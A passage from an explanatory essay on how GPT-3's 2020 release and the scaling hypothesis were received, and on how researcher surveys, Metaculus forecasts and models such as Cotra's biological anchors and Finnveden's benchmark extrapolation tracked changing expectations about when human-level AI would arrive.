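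### A quiet release and a disappointed reader

According to Gwern, OpenAI released the paper without a blog post or media campaign, and it drew little discussion beyond some dismissive remarks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* even dates GPT-3's unveiling to July, two months after the paper came out.

The most detailed early criticism came from nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who worked with language models and ran a GPT-2 bot. In "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", posted within days of the release, nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had been an advance because it showed what larger transformers could do, which everyone knew by 2020. In nostalgebraist's view, the new paper added only a set of mediocre benchmark scores. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning, and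 the record was 89.0.

nostalgebraist also doubted that the model was learning much from its examples. Most of the gain on SuperGLUE came from the first one. The scores support this: on the questions used for development, GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no example, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. Some of that first gain was probably only the model finding out what form the answer should take, since with no example it got 0% on the word-meaning test, where guessing gets 50%.

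The arithmetic results puzzled nostalgebraist for a similar reason. Anyone who can add doesn't need 50 worked examples, and it is hard to see how a fiftieth would help after the first 49. If GPT-3 had learned addition in training, the task was a poor test of learning from a prompt. If it was working out the rules from the examples, that would be an astonishing general ability, which could be checked by using invented operations instead of real ones. A far more interesting task, in nostalgebraist's view, was using a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition, but the team had tried this with only a handful of words.

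In the most popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted much of this but drew a different conclusion. In Kokotajlo's view, the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same design would give more impressive and more general abilities, and GPT-3 had confirmed it. It didn't matter that the method was old. If anything, that made the test cleaner, because the improvement couldn't be credited to a new idea.

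nostalgebraist answered that on many individual tasks the few-shot scores had nearly flattened out by 175 billion parameters, well below those of fine-tuned models. Another commenter, dxu, listed eight tasks on which the scores had stayed flat or noisy and then risen sharply, several of them only at the largest size, and argued that the flat tasks might do the same later. To nostalgebraist these looked like noise.

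Each of them was right about some of the tasks. One of the tests on dxu's list has only 56 questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost 2 points. But the arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems each, and a rise from about 50% to 100% can't be noise. Noise is also unlikely to explain the rise from 70% to 77% on BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions. These results don't show that the flat tasks would have improved sharply with more scale, which was dxu's guess.

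nostalgebraist later reviewed the post and stood by most of it, but withdrew the claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable. It had been valuable to learn what happens at that scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". The review also admits to a misreading. nostalgebraist had taken few-shot learning for a laboratory curiosity, since a few days spent preparing labelled data would usually work better, and had not realised that OpenAI meant people to use the model that way.

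Gwern reached the opposite verdict on the paper but shared some of the contempt for its benchmarks. Gwern wrote that nobody would expect GPT-3's inventive and funny writing from its scores, which poor prompts had lowered. Gwern also gave much more weight to the curve. Returns had not diminished by 100 billion parameters, though other large models had suggested they would.

### July 2020

GPT-3 became famous when people outside OpenAI could try it. *GPT-3 demos*, a collection of early examples in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that only a few companies and researchers had access at first, and everyone else had to join a waiting list. In July OpenAI began sending out more invitations. Users could not fine-tune the models, according to a thread collected by the news site AIhub. They typed in some text and the model continued it, so they made every public example by writing prompts.

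The web developer Sharif Shameem used GPT-3 to write code for web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and said that two samples in the prompt had been enough. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a story about Twitter in Jerome's style. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* reported both examples. It also quoted the programmer John Carmack, who said the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code "does generate a slight shiver." According to the news site The Business of Business, OpenAI had gained 16,000 Twitter followers since May, 5,000 of them in five days in mid-July.

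Shameem's web pages made a stronger impression than a table of scores, but they are weaker evidence, because people post their best results and seldom say how many attempts they threw away. The GPT-3 team had guarded against this in parts of the paper by using the first output for every made-up word and promising to release 500 unselected samples of the model's writing. The examples on Twitter had no such safeguards. They could show that GPT-3 was able to do something, which was news when it produced working code, but not how often it would succeed.

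Failures were just as easy to find. The developer Kevin Lacker put a series of questions to GPT-3, and Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) highlighted two of the answers. GPT-3 said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster and, in reply to a nonsense question, that there are three bonks in a quoit. On 19 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes.

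Access to GPT-3 was also a grievance. The AI news site Synced (2020) reported in early August that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, had repeatedly asked for access without success. Whatever one thinks of the model, it was fair to object to OpenAI choosing who could test its claims.

### Did it understand anything?

An MIT Technology Review headline called GPT-3 shockingly good and "completely mindless". The article described GPT-3 as a huge scrapbook that glued together snippets of text from the internet, and said its blunders revealed a total lack of common sense. Marcus and Davis (2020) made the fullest version of this case in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in late August. They asked whether GPT-3 was an important step towards a machine that could reason as broadly as a person, and concluded from its answers to their test questions that it had a poor grasp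 of reality and no idea what it was talking about.

Brown and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They thought that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits, and suggested adding reinforcement learning, images or goals learned from people. They concluded only that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems.

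One reply to critics at the time was that understanding might matter less than they assumed. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher quoted in Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*, agreed that GPT-3 was "dumb as a pile of rocks", but to him the big story was that piles of rocks could do many things people had thought required intelligence.

Gwern had a more ambitious answer, which connected GPT-3's blunders to the scaling curve. A model that gives high probability to ice cream melting in a freezer will give too little to the words people actually write, which adds slightly to its loss. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, such mistakes make up much of its remaining loss. Gwern argued that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to avoid these mistakes, so further training at larger scale could remove them. He admitted that this argument had never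 been convincing on its own, because a real model might need more text than exists, or might use its capacity to memorise facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 had made the argument more believable by improving in line with the curve. The tests by Marcus and Davis were good evidence about GPT-3, but they could not show whether a larger model would make the same mistakes.

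## Who changed their minds before ChatGPT, and how many?

Some people changed their minds about AI in 2020, when GPT-3 stayed on the scaling curve, and a few wrote down by how much. Most researchers apparently did not change theirs. In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, machine-learning researchers gave almost the same date for human-level AI as they had in 2016. In 2023, they gave a date 13 years earlier.

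### Two accounts from 2020

Irpan's post of August 2020 is unusually precise. It defines general AI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and compares Irpan's 2015 forecasts with new ones. Irpan updated the forecasts again in 2024.

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress expected from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
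| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

Irpan moved the 50% date by five years, a modest change for someone who had come to take scaling seriously. The 10% date moved by ten years, partly because Irpan had been surprised by machine learning more often than expected and decided that the 2015 forecast, with only five years between the 10% and 50% dates, had been too confident. Irpan based the exact size of the changes on "a gut feeling".

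Irpan gave several other reasons. Researchers tend to judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have now and forget that the tools will improve. Small improvements also multiply, so ten things that each get 1.26 times better give a tenfold gain. Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than Irpan expected, for images as well as text, which weakened the worry that people could never label enough examples. Irpan also saw room for models to keep growing. Since they had improved over the hundredfold increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3, it wouldn't be too strange if they improved over another. Slow progress in transfer learning, which means reusing what a model has learned on one task for another, was a reason to expect AI to advance more slowly.

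Irpan changed the forecast before people began trying out GPT-3. The model prompted the post, and its range impressed Irpan, but Irpan didn't think it was enough on its own to justify a radical change of view.

In 2024, with ChatGPT in wide use, Irpan kept 2045 as the date for a 50% chance of general AI and changed only the earlier dates. Irpan reasoned that general AI would arrive fairly soon if scaling kept working and would take a long time if it stopped. Irpan also explained the 2020 change more simply than in the original post, saying the main reason was that the scaling hypothesis had shown merit. In 2020 that had been one reason among several, and Irpan had said the biggest shift was having some idea of how anyone could get to general AI at all. The two explanations are compatible, but the later one gives more weight to scaling.

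Gwern was among those who had expected that by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, returns would have fallen so far that further scaling would be hard to justify. When GPT-3 stayed on the scaling curve, Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful.

This is a clear case of someone making a prediction, seeing it fail and saying so. But Gwern recorded the prediction in the same essay that reported its failure, and gave no probabilities or dates for general AI, so we can't measure how much Gwern's expectations changed. The essay is a good guide to the argument, but Gwern has kept revising it and it now cites work from 2021, so it is an imperfect record of what Gwern believed in the summer of 2020.

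Gwern wrote in the essay that the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular, and so hard to prove in advance, that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3.

### Later memories and a joke

In the 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei recalled being only about 50% confident in 2019, seven years earlier. He remembers claiming at the time that success was much more likely than anyone else thought.

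It isn't entirely clear what Amodei gave a 50% chance. He contrasts the figure with his present 90% confidence that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but in 2019 he may have meant something less specific. In the same interview he says that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017. Both statements can be true, since people often work on ideas they think have an even chance of being right. But a reader could cite the interview to argue either that Amodei was convinced two years before the scaling laws or that he was still undecided when he saw them.

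Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is even harder to classify. Gwern quotes him as saying that extrapolating GPT-3's performance suggests "the answer to life, the universe and everything is just 4.398 trillion parameters." That number is about 25 times the size of GPT-3 and equals 2 to the power of 42, which is the answer to the same question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The joke shows that Hinton had noticed the extrapolation and found it striking, funny or both. He gave no date or probability, so the quote is not enough evidence to count him as an early convert.

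People also tend to remember their predictions as better than they were once they know the outcome. Gwern's May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, says that GPT-3 had a cool reception, but that half a year later, after users had been impressed and the paper had won an award, researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". Gwern names no one, gives no count and enjoys the complaint too much for it to serve as a measurement. It is still a good reason to distrust undated claims of foresight.

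Recollections are also subject to selection bias. Interviewers ask Amodei about 2019 because his bet on scaling succeeded. Researchers who gave some other approach an even chance in 2019, and were wrong, get fewer interviews about it. Even honest recollections from successful people would therefore make early belief in scaling look more common, and better justified, than it was. Those recollections also wouldn't show how many of these people's colleagues agreed with them at the time. Measuring that requires forecasts and surveys that people completed before they knew the outcome.

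### The forecasters who moved early, then moved back

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy. It combines their forecasts into a single prediction and keeps a dated record that nobody can revise. Many of its users follow AI closely, so if GPT-3 quickly changed anyone's mind, the Metaculus predictions should have shifted soon after its release.

Forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds more than once before ChatGPT. In April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported that the site's date for the first general AI had dropped six years, to 2036. Greg Colbourn replied that the date had been even earlier in August 2020, shortly after GPT-3 became famous, when it stood at 2032, and that it had then risen to 2047 by October 2021.

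The rise is hard to explain by anything that happened in AI. Colbourn wondered whether people were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. Gwern, commenting on a later post (Leong, 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*), remembered 2021 as a year full of results that supported scaling, and couldn't find an event that matched the turning point, which seemed to fall around December. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to show which month it fell in.

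The essayist Scott Alexander describes a similar pattern in *Through a Glass Darkly* for the easier of the site's two main questions on general AI. The forecast date began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its large language model PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. Alexander thinks the forecasters overreacted to GPT-3 by taking 20 years off their forecast, then added 15 back "for approximately no reason".

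In the easier forecasting question, a single system had to pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. In the harder one, it had to answer expert-level questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. In both, it also had to pass for human in conversation and explain its choices. Ryan Carey warned Leong's readers that AI had already almost solved the four tasks that made up the criteria, and that solving them would fall well short of automating all human work.

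This makes it risky to compare 2036 with the 2060 that researchers gave in surveys, because researchers were asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the weak criteria probably don't explain the whole gap. According to Alexander, Metaculus users expected only one to five years between a system that met either set of criteria and one that could beat people at everything. Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

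The other difficulty is that the group of forecasters kept changing. Basil Halperin, another of Leong's commenters, noted that the number of forecasters on the question had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. The date could have moved earlier because existing forecasters changed their minds, or because people who already expected AI soon had joined.

A rough calculation shows that the newcomers could have had a large effect. Suppose the site took a simple median and all 70 newcomers gave early dates. The median of 354 forecasts is about the 177th, and 70 of the forecasts before it would be from newcomers. The new median would therefore be about the 107th of the original 284 forecasts, or their 38th percentile. If the original forecasts were spread over several decades, that date could easily be six years before the old median, even if nobody had changed their mind. Metaculus uses a more complicated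 average, and some newcomers presumably gave late dates, so the real effect was probably smaller.

A commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast had a related worry that a burst of attention from blogs and forums had brought in many of the new forecasters, who had no money at stake and might have been following the crowd. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quotes, gave the kinder explanation that people often change a forecast because exciting news prompts them to think the question through again. If so, even a sincere change made a week after a paper may owe little to its contents.

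The Metaculus record is still the best evidence that a group of people changed their expectations before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2022, several hundred forecasters collectively expected some form of general AI in the 2030s. But the forecasts from the previous two years don't suggest that GPT-3 had convinced them.

### Language researchers in 2022

Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were the people best placed to judge GPT-3. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them about scale for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), and also asked them to guess how others in the field would answer.

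One statement was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree, but 17% did. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

More than 72% of respondents also thought the field focused too much on scaling up models, though the average guess among all respondents was that 58% would think so. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure drawn from linguistics, and 51% thought it would require strong assumptions built in by experts. Asked where the most influential advances of the next decade would come from, respondents most often chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks (33%), though they had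 expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer.

In the same survey, however, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general AI. Only 17% thought scale was enough even for language, so at least about 40% must have accepted that scaling had brought real progress while doubting that it would solve everything. A single question about whether people "believed in scaling" would not have identified this group.

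The 17% question was also worded strictly. Someone who expected scaling to solve all but one or two problems in the field should have disagreed. Michael and colleagues offered no neutral answer because they wanted people to pick a side. The result is therefore good evidence that few NLP researchers held the strongest view of scale, but weaker evidence of how many held a milder one.

The sample was also not ideal. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the requirement of at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, and they made up about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. About 73% worked in universities, which may have made them warier of a method that favours rich companies. But 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. American respondents were about twice as likely as Europeans to agree that a model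 trained only on text could understand language in some sense, and people who agreed tended to be more hopeful about scale. These biases push in opposite directions, and correcting for either is unlikely to turn 17% into a majority.

Nobody had asked the same questions in 2019, so the survey can't show how many people had changed their minds. The share who agreed might have more than tripled, from say 5% before GPT-3 to 17%, or it might have been 17% all along. The survey does show that two years after GPT-3 most of the field still didn't agree, though its members thought agreement was much more common than it was.

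That mistake may explain why the story of a mass conversion in 2020 is so easy to believe. Companies were spending heavily on large models, and enthusiasts talked about them a lot. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in the same month the survey opened, Gwern, a fierce advocate of scaling, called it "still a minority paradigm" and said that many of its opponents had nonetheless come to see themselves as a powerless minority. The survey supports both observations, since it found that sceptics were a large majority and underestimated their own numbers.

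### A date that hardly moved for six years

The research group AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which makes it possible to measure how expectations changed. Each time, it asked people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, a similar-sounding question. The results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), with one figure for 2016 from Alexander.

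| Survey | Responses | 10% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers saw GPT-2, the scaling laws, GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM. The date by which they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved by one year, and the other two dates moved later.

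These figures vary slightly with how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts first reported the date from its 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data again. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same 2016 responses by combining them differently. A shift of a year or two therefore can't be distinguished from no change.

AI Impacts gave a larger figure for the change, describing the timeline as about eight years shorter because researchers put the 50% date 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so only about two reflect a change in expectations.

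The average could have stayed nearly flat even if some researchers changed their minds. In the 2016 results, the average probability of human-level AI rises from 10% by 2025 to 50% by 2061, or a little over one percentage point a year, so a rise of about one point would bring the 50% date forward by one year. If each researcher who changed their mind raised their estimate for 2060 from 50% to 90%, one in every 40 respondents would be enough to produce that shift. A much larger group would fit the results only if many other researchers had moved the other way, or if the 2022 respondents had started out more sceptical than the 2016 respondents. The latter is possible because, as Alexander notes, only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part before.

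In 2022, the survey's respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if hardware had become only 5 times cheaper over a period when it actually became 20 times cheaper. The median answer was 60% less, compared with 50% less for half as much progress in algorithms and 25% less for half as much research effort. The typical respondent therefore attributed much of AI's past progress to cheaper computing, but still didn't expect human-level AI any sooner than the respondents of 2016 had.

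It is also possible that many of them hadn't thought much about the date. The 70-to-100-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" suggests some were making up an answer on the spot. Alexander found further signs of this in the forecasts for narrower milestones. In 2022 the respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. In the six years between surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years across all the milestones, as if people were partly picking a number of years that sounded reasonable and adding it to the current year.

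This makes the surveys less reliable as predictions, but it matters less for judging who had changed their minds. A researcher whom GPT-3 had persuaded that human-level AI was coming much sooner would presumably have had an answer ready, and the surveys suggest that few did.

### The change after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task had moved from 2060 to 2047. The equivalent date for every occupation had moved 48 years earlier.

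The shift is too large to be explained by details of the method. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but the team found that this made no notable difference. The wording of the question mattered much more, as it had in 2019. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away with one wording and 34 with the other. Even the longer estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

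So the broad change came in the year or so after the summer of 2022. The timing suggests ChatGPT was a cause, but the survey can't separate its effect from that of other events, including the release of GPT-4, rival chatbots from Google and Anthropic, and two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI. The respondents also changed their general outlook more than their specific forecasts. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of only one year, and for 11 of them it moved later.

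More recent surveys help to show that the change in expectations also had limits. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers about general AI, defined as a system that could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

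Once the other 20% is counted, the date by which the experts thought general AI more likely than not was roughly the late 2050s. Of the cases in which it arrives this century, they put 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, and an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of those cases. The panel was a different group from the researchers of 2023, but its date was no earlier than theirs, even though its definition of general AI was less demanding because it left out physical work. Irpan's 2020 forecast, which had seemed a modest change at the time, was earlier than both.

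Most researchers also continued to doubt that scale was enough, even well after ChatGPT had become famous. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. According to The Decoder, the survey accompanied a study that 24 researchers carried out between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025.

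One survey can't show that scepticism was growing, as TechSpot described it, and the nearest earlier comparison doesn't suggest that it was. In the 2022 NLP survey, 83% of those who took a side rejected the idea that scaling would solve practically every important problem in their field. The questions and the respondents were different, so the fall from 83% to 76% means little. But between the two surveys, researchers brought forward their estimated date for human-level AI by more than a decade, and most of them apparently did so without accepting that bigger versions of the same systems would reach it.

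## How did forecasters and strategists act on the curves?

By the summer of 2022 most researchers had not brought forward their date for human-level AI, but a few people had already used the scaling laws to set dates, budgets and policies. The curves let them estimate what a better model would cost and when a laboratory could afford it, whereas someone who had only read GPT-3's stories might have guessed only that its successor would write better ones. The formula fitted to the GPT-3 models implies that cutting the loss by a further 10% takes about nine times the compute. At the price of compute given in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), GPT-3's training run cost about $1.3 million, so the next 10% cut would cost about $12 million.

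### Biological anchors

The most elaborate of these calculations came from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. In September 2020 she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her calculation estimates only the year in which someone could afford the compute to train a single AI model that would have this effect if people used copies of it everywhere.

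Cotra started from the human brain, as she explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). The brain has around 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to between one and ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need ten times as many operations a second, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail.

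That is the computation needed to run the model. The computation needed to train it depends on how much data it has to learn from. To estimate this, Cotra converted the processing power into a number of parameters, using the ratio between the two in existing networks, and then used scaling laws to predict how many data points a network of that size would need.

Some data points take much longer to produce than others. GPT-3 gets feedback on every token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. A model learning to run a research project might have to work for weeks before anyone could tell whether a change to its parameters had helped. Cotra called this interval the effective horizon length. Training compute is then

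operations per second × data points × seconds per data point,

where a second means the time in which a person would take in the same amount of data. With 10¹⁶ operations a second and a horizon of 30 seconds, 3 × 10¹⁴ data points would take about 10³² operations.

Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra used three ranges and added three other ways of deriving an estimate from biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* describes the six anchors and the weight she gave each.

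| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses by age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
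| Long horizon | Large network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the medium-horizon median is 100 billion times larger.

These numbers relied on a lot of judgement. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ in 32 years (10⁹ seconds), which is less than Google used to train PaLM in 2022. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the brain's total, partly because a low figure implied a good chance that the largest systems of the time were already transformative, which they plainly weren't.

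The other half of the model estimates what developers could afford. Cotra assumed that:

- The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and twice as many every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

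For 2040, this gives a budget of about $180 billion at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, enough for about 5 × 10³⁰ operations. Twenty years of better algorithms would make each operation as useful as about 250 operations with 2020 algorithms, for a total equivalent to roughly 10³³. That exceeds the short-horizon median, about equals the genome median and is far below the medium-horizon median. The model repeats the calculation for each year from 2025 to 2100 and computes the weighted probability that the budget covers the computation needed.

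Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. According to a comparison by Epoch AI, a method based largely on how long people have worked on AI without success gave only 11% by 2050.

### How firm was the date?

Cotra's estimate of the compute required for transformative AI spanned about 22 powers of ten, and she told Filan that people should remain very uncertain after reading the report. Her median date for its arrival was 2090 under conservative assumptions and 2040 under aggressive ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%.

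Cotra's forecast also applied the scaling laws to models much larger than those in which they had been measured. Her 80% range for the size of a transformative model ran from 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, about twice the size of GPT-3, to 10¹⁸. Kaplan and colleagues had measured the need for data in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and expected their laws to break down at around a trillion (10¹²).

The estimate of algorithmic progress had the weakest support. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study which found that the compute image classifiers needed to reach a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work more directly on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified this estimate as the largest reason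 her date was too late.

Anyone who disagreed with an input to Cotra's model could change it and see how the forecast date moved. One reader of the draft pointed out that people who thought data was the bottleneck could enter their own trend for data and still use the framework. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected quite different hardware costs, spending and algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and that putting their figures into her model changed its output substantially.

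The Chinchilla finding that large models need more text implied a later or earlier date depending on what a forecaster held fixed. Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so the finding implied more data, more compute and a later date. A forecaster waiting for a particular loss could expect it sooner, because developers could reach it with less compute.

### What the forecast was for

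Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a good case for a probability in the tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If there was, Cotra told Filan, it would put more money into AI risk and could target it more narrowly, since there was a fair chance that it already knew which institutions and kinds of network would matter. If the plausible dates were all 40 to 80 years away, it would make more sense to work with high-school students and on broad education, and to talk to people "whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years."

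The forecast supported the shorter horizon, but Open Philanthropy had already been acting on it. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, so the forecast is weaker evidence that a curve changed the funder's mind. Cotra's model did give the organisation a reason it could explain to outsiders, which she considered important for persuading people to work on the problem.

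Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. She moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly build the rest. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. The narrower requirement made it more plausible that a smaller model, trained on shorter tasks, would suffice. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

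New AI models played a smaller part. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had given that an 80% chance in her model from the start, so the continued improvement justified only a modest change. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, and she was unsure how much weight to give them.

### Extrapolating GPT-3's scores

Cotra's framework was of little use for predicting what the next few language models could do. In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate this from the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper.

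Plotting the scores against model size would have been misleading. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which by Kaplan's laws was far more than the small ones needed, so the small ones were unusually good for their size. Finnveden used loss instead, in four steps:

1. Group the benchmarks into 11 categories, and rescale the few-shot scores so that 0 is the result of guessing and 1 is the best achievable.
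2. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the loss, and fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve.
3. Extend each fit to find the loss at which scores would approach the maximum.
4. Use Kaplan's formula for loss to find the cheapest combination of parameters, *N*, and tokens, *D*, that reaches it. Training then takes 6*ND* operations, at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ per dollar.

The procedure assumes that a model's loss is a good guide to its scores, regardless of how the developer reached that loss. Finnveden stated this assumption explicitly and thought it was safe for averages over many tasks.

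In Brown and colleagues' graph, average accuracy rises faster towards the largest model, but ten of the benchmarks are arithmetic tests, on which performance improved suddenly. When Finnveden grouped the benchmarks and gave each category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared, and GPT-3 performed about as well as the smaller models' results would have suggested. Finnveden didn't extend straight lines for arithmetic, unscrambling words or a deliberately difficult inference test, because their results clearly didn't follow one.

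Finnveden estimated that near-maximum scores would require at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. Finnveden thought 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software might reduce that to $10–100 billion, even allowing for difficulties such as a shortage of text, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware might reduce it further to $1–10 billion.

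Finnveden expected that a model with such scores could fairly easily take over a lot of customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not most human work. This is more useful than saying "GPT-3 is impressive", because a company could compare the model's price with the wages for those jobs.

The extrapolated scores approached their maximum at roughly Cotra's median estimate of the number of parameters a transformative model would need. Finnveden counted this as some evidence for her estimate. It can't be strong evidence, because an S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate before it starts to bend, and most of these curves hadn't.

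### The argument that scaling would soon be unaffordable

Over the next few years, some people who followed AI extended Carey's warning about costs and used the growth curve for compute to predict a slowdown. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. They therefore expected the growth to stop before then. Unless general AI arrived first, they thought, progress would slow and a new "AI winter", a period of disappointment and falling investment, would follow.

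The arithmetic is correct if one accepts the growth rate. The table below shows how long the cost of the largest training run would take to rise from $1 million to $1 trillion if, as Cotra assumed, the price of compute halves every two and a half years.

| Compute doubles every | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in cost | Years from $1 million to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 8.7 times | 6 |
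| 6 months | 4 times | 3.0 times | 12 |
| 10 months | 2.3 times | 1.7 times | 25 |

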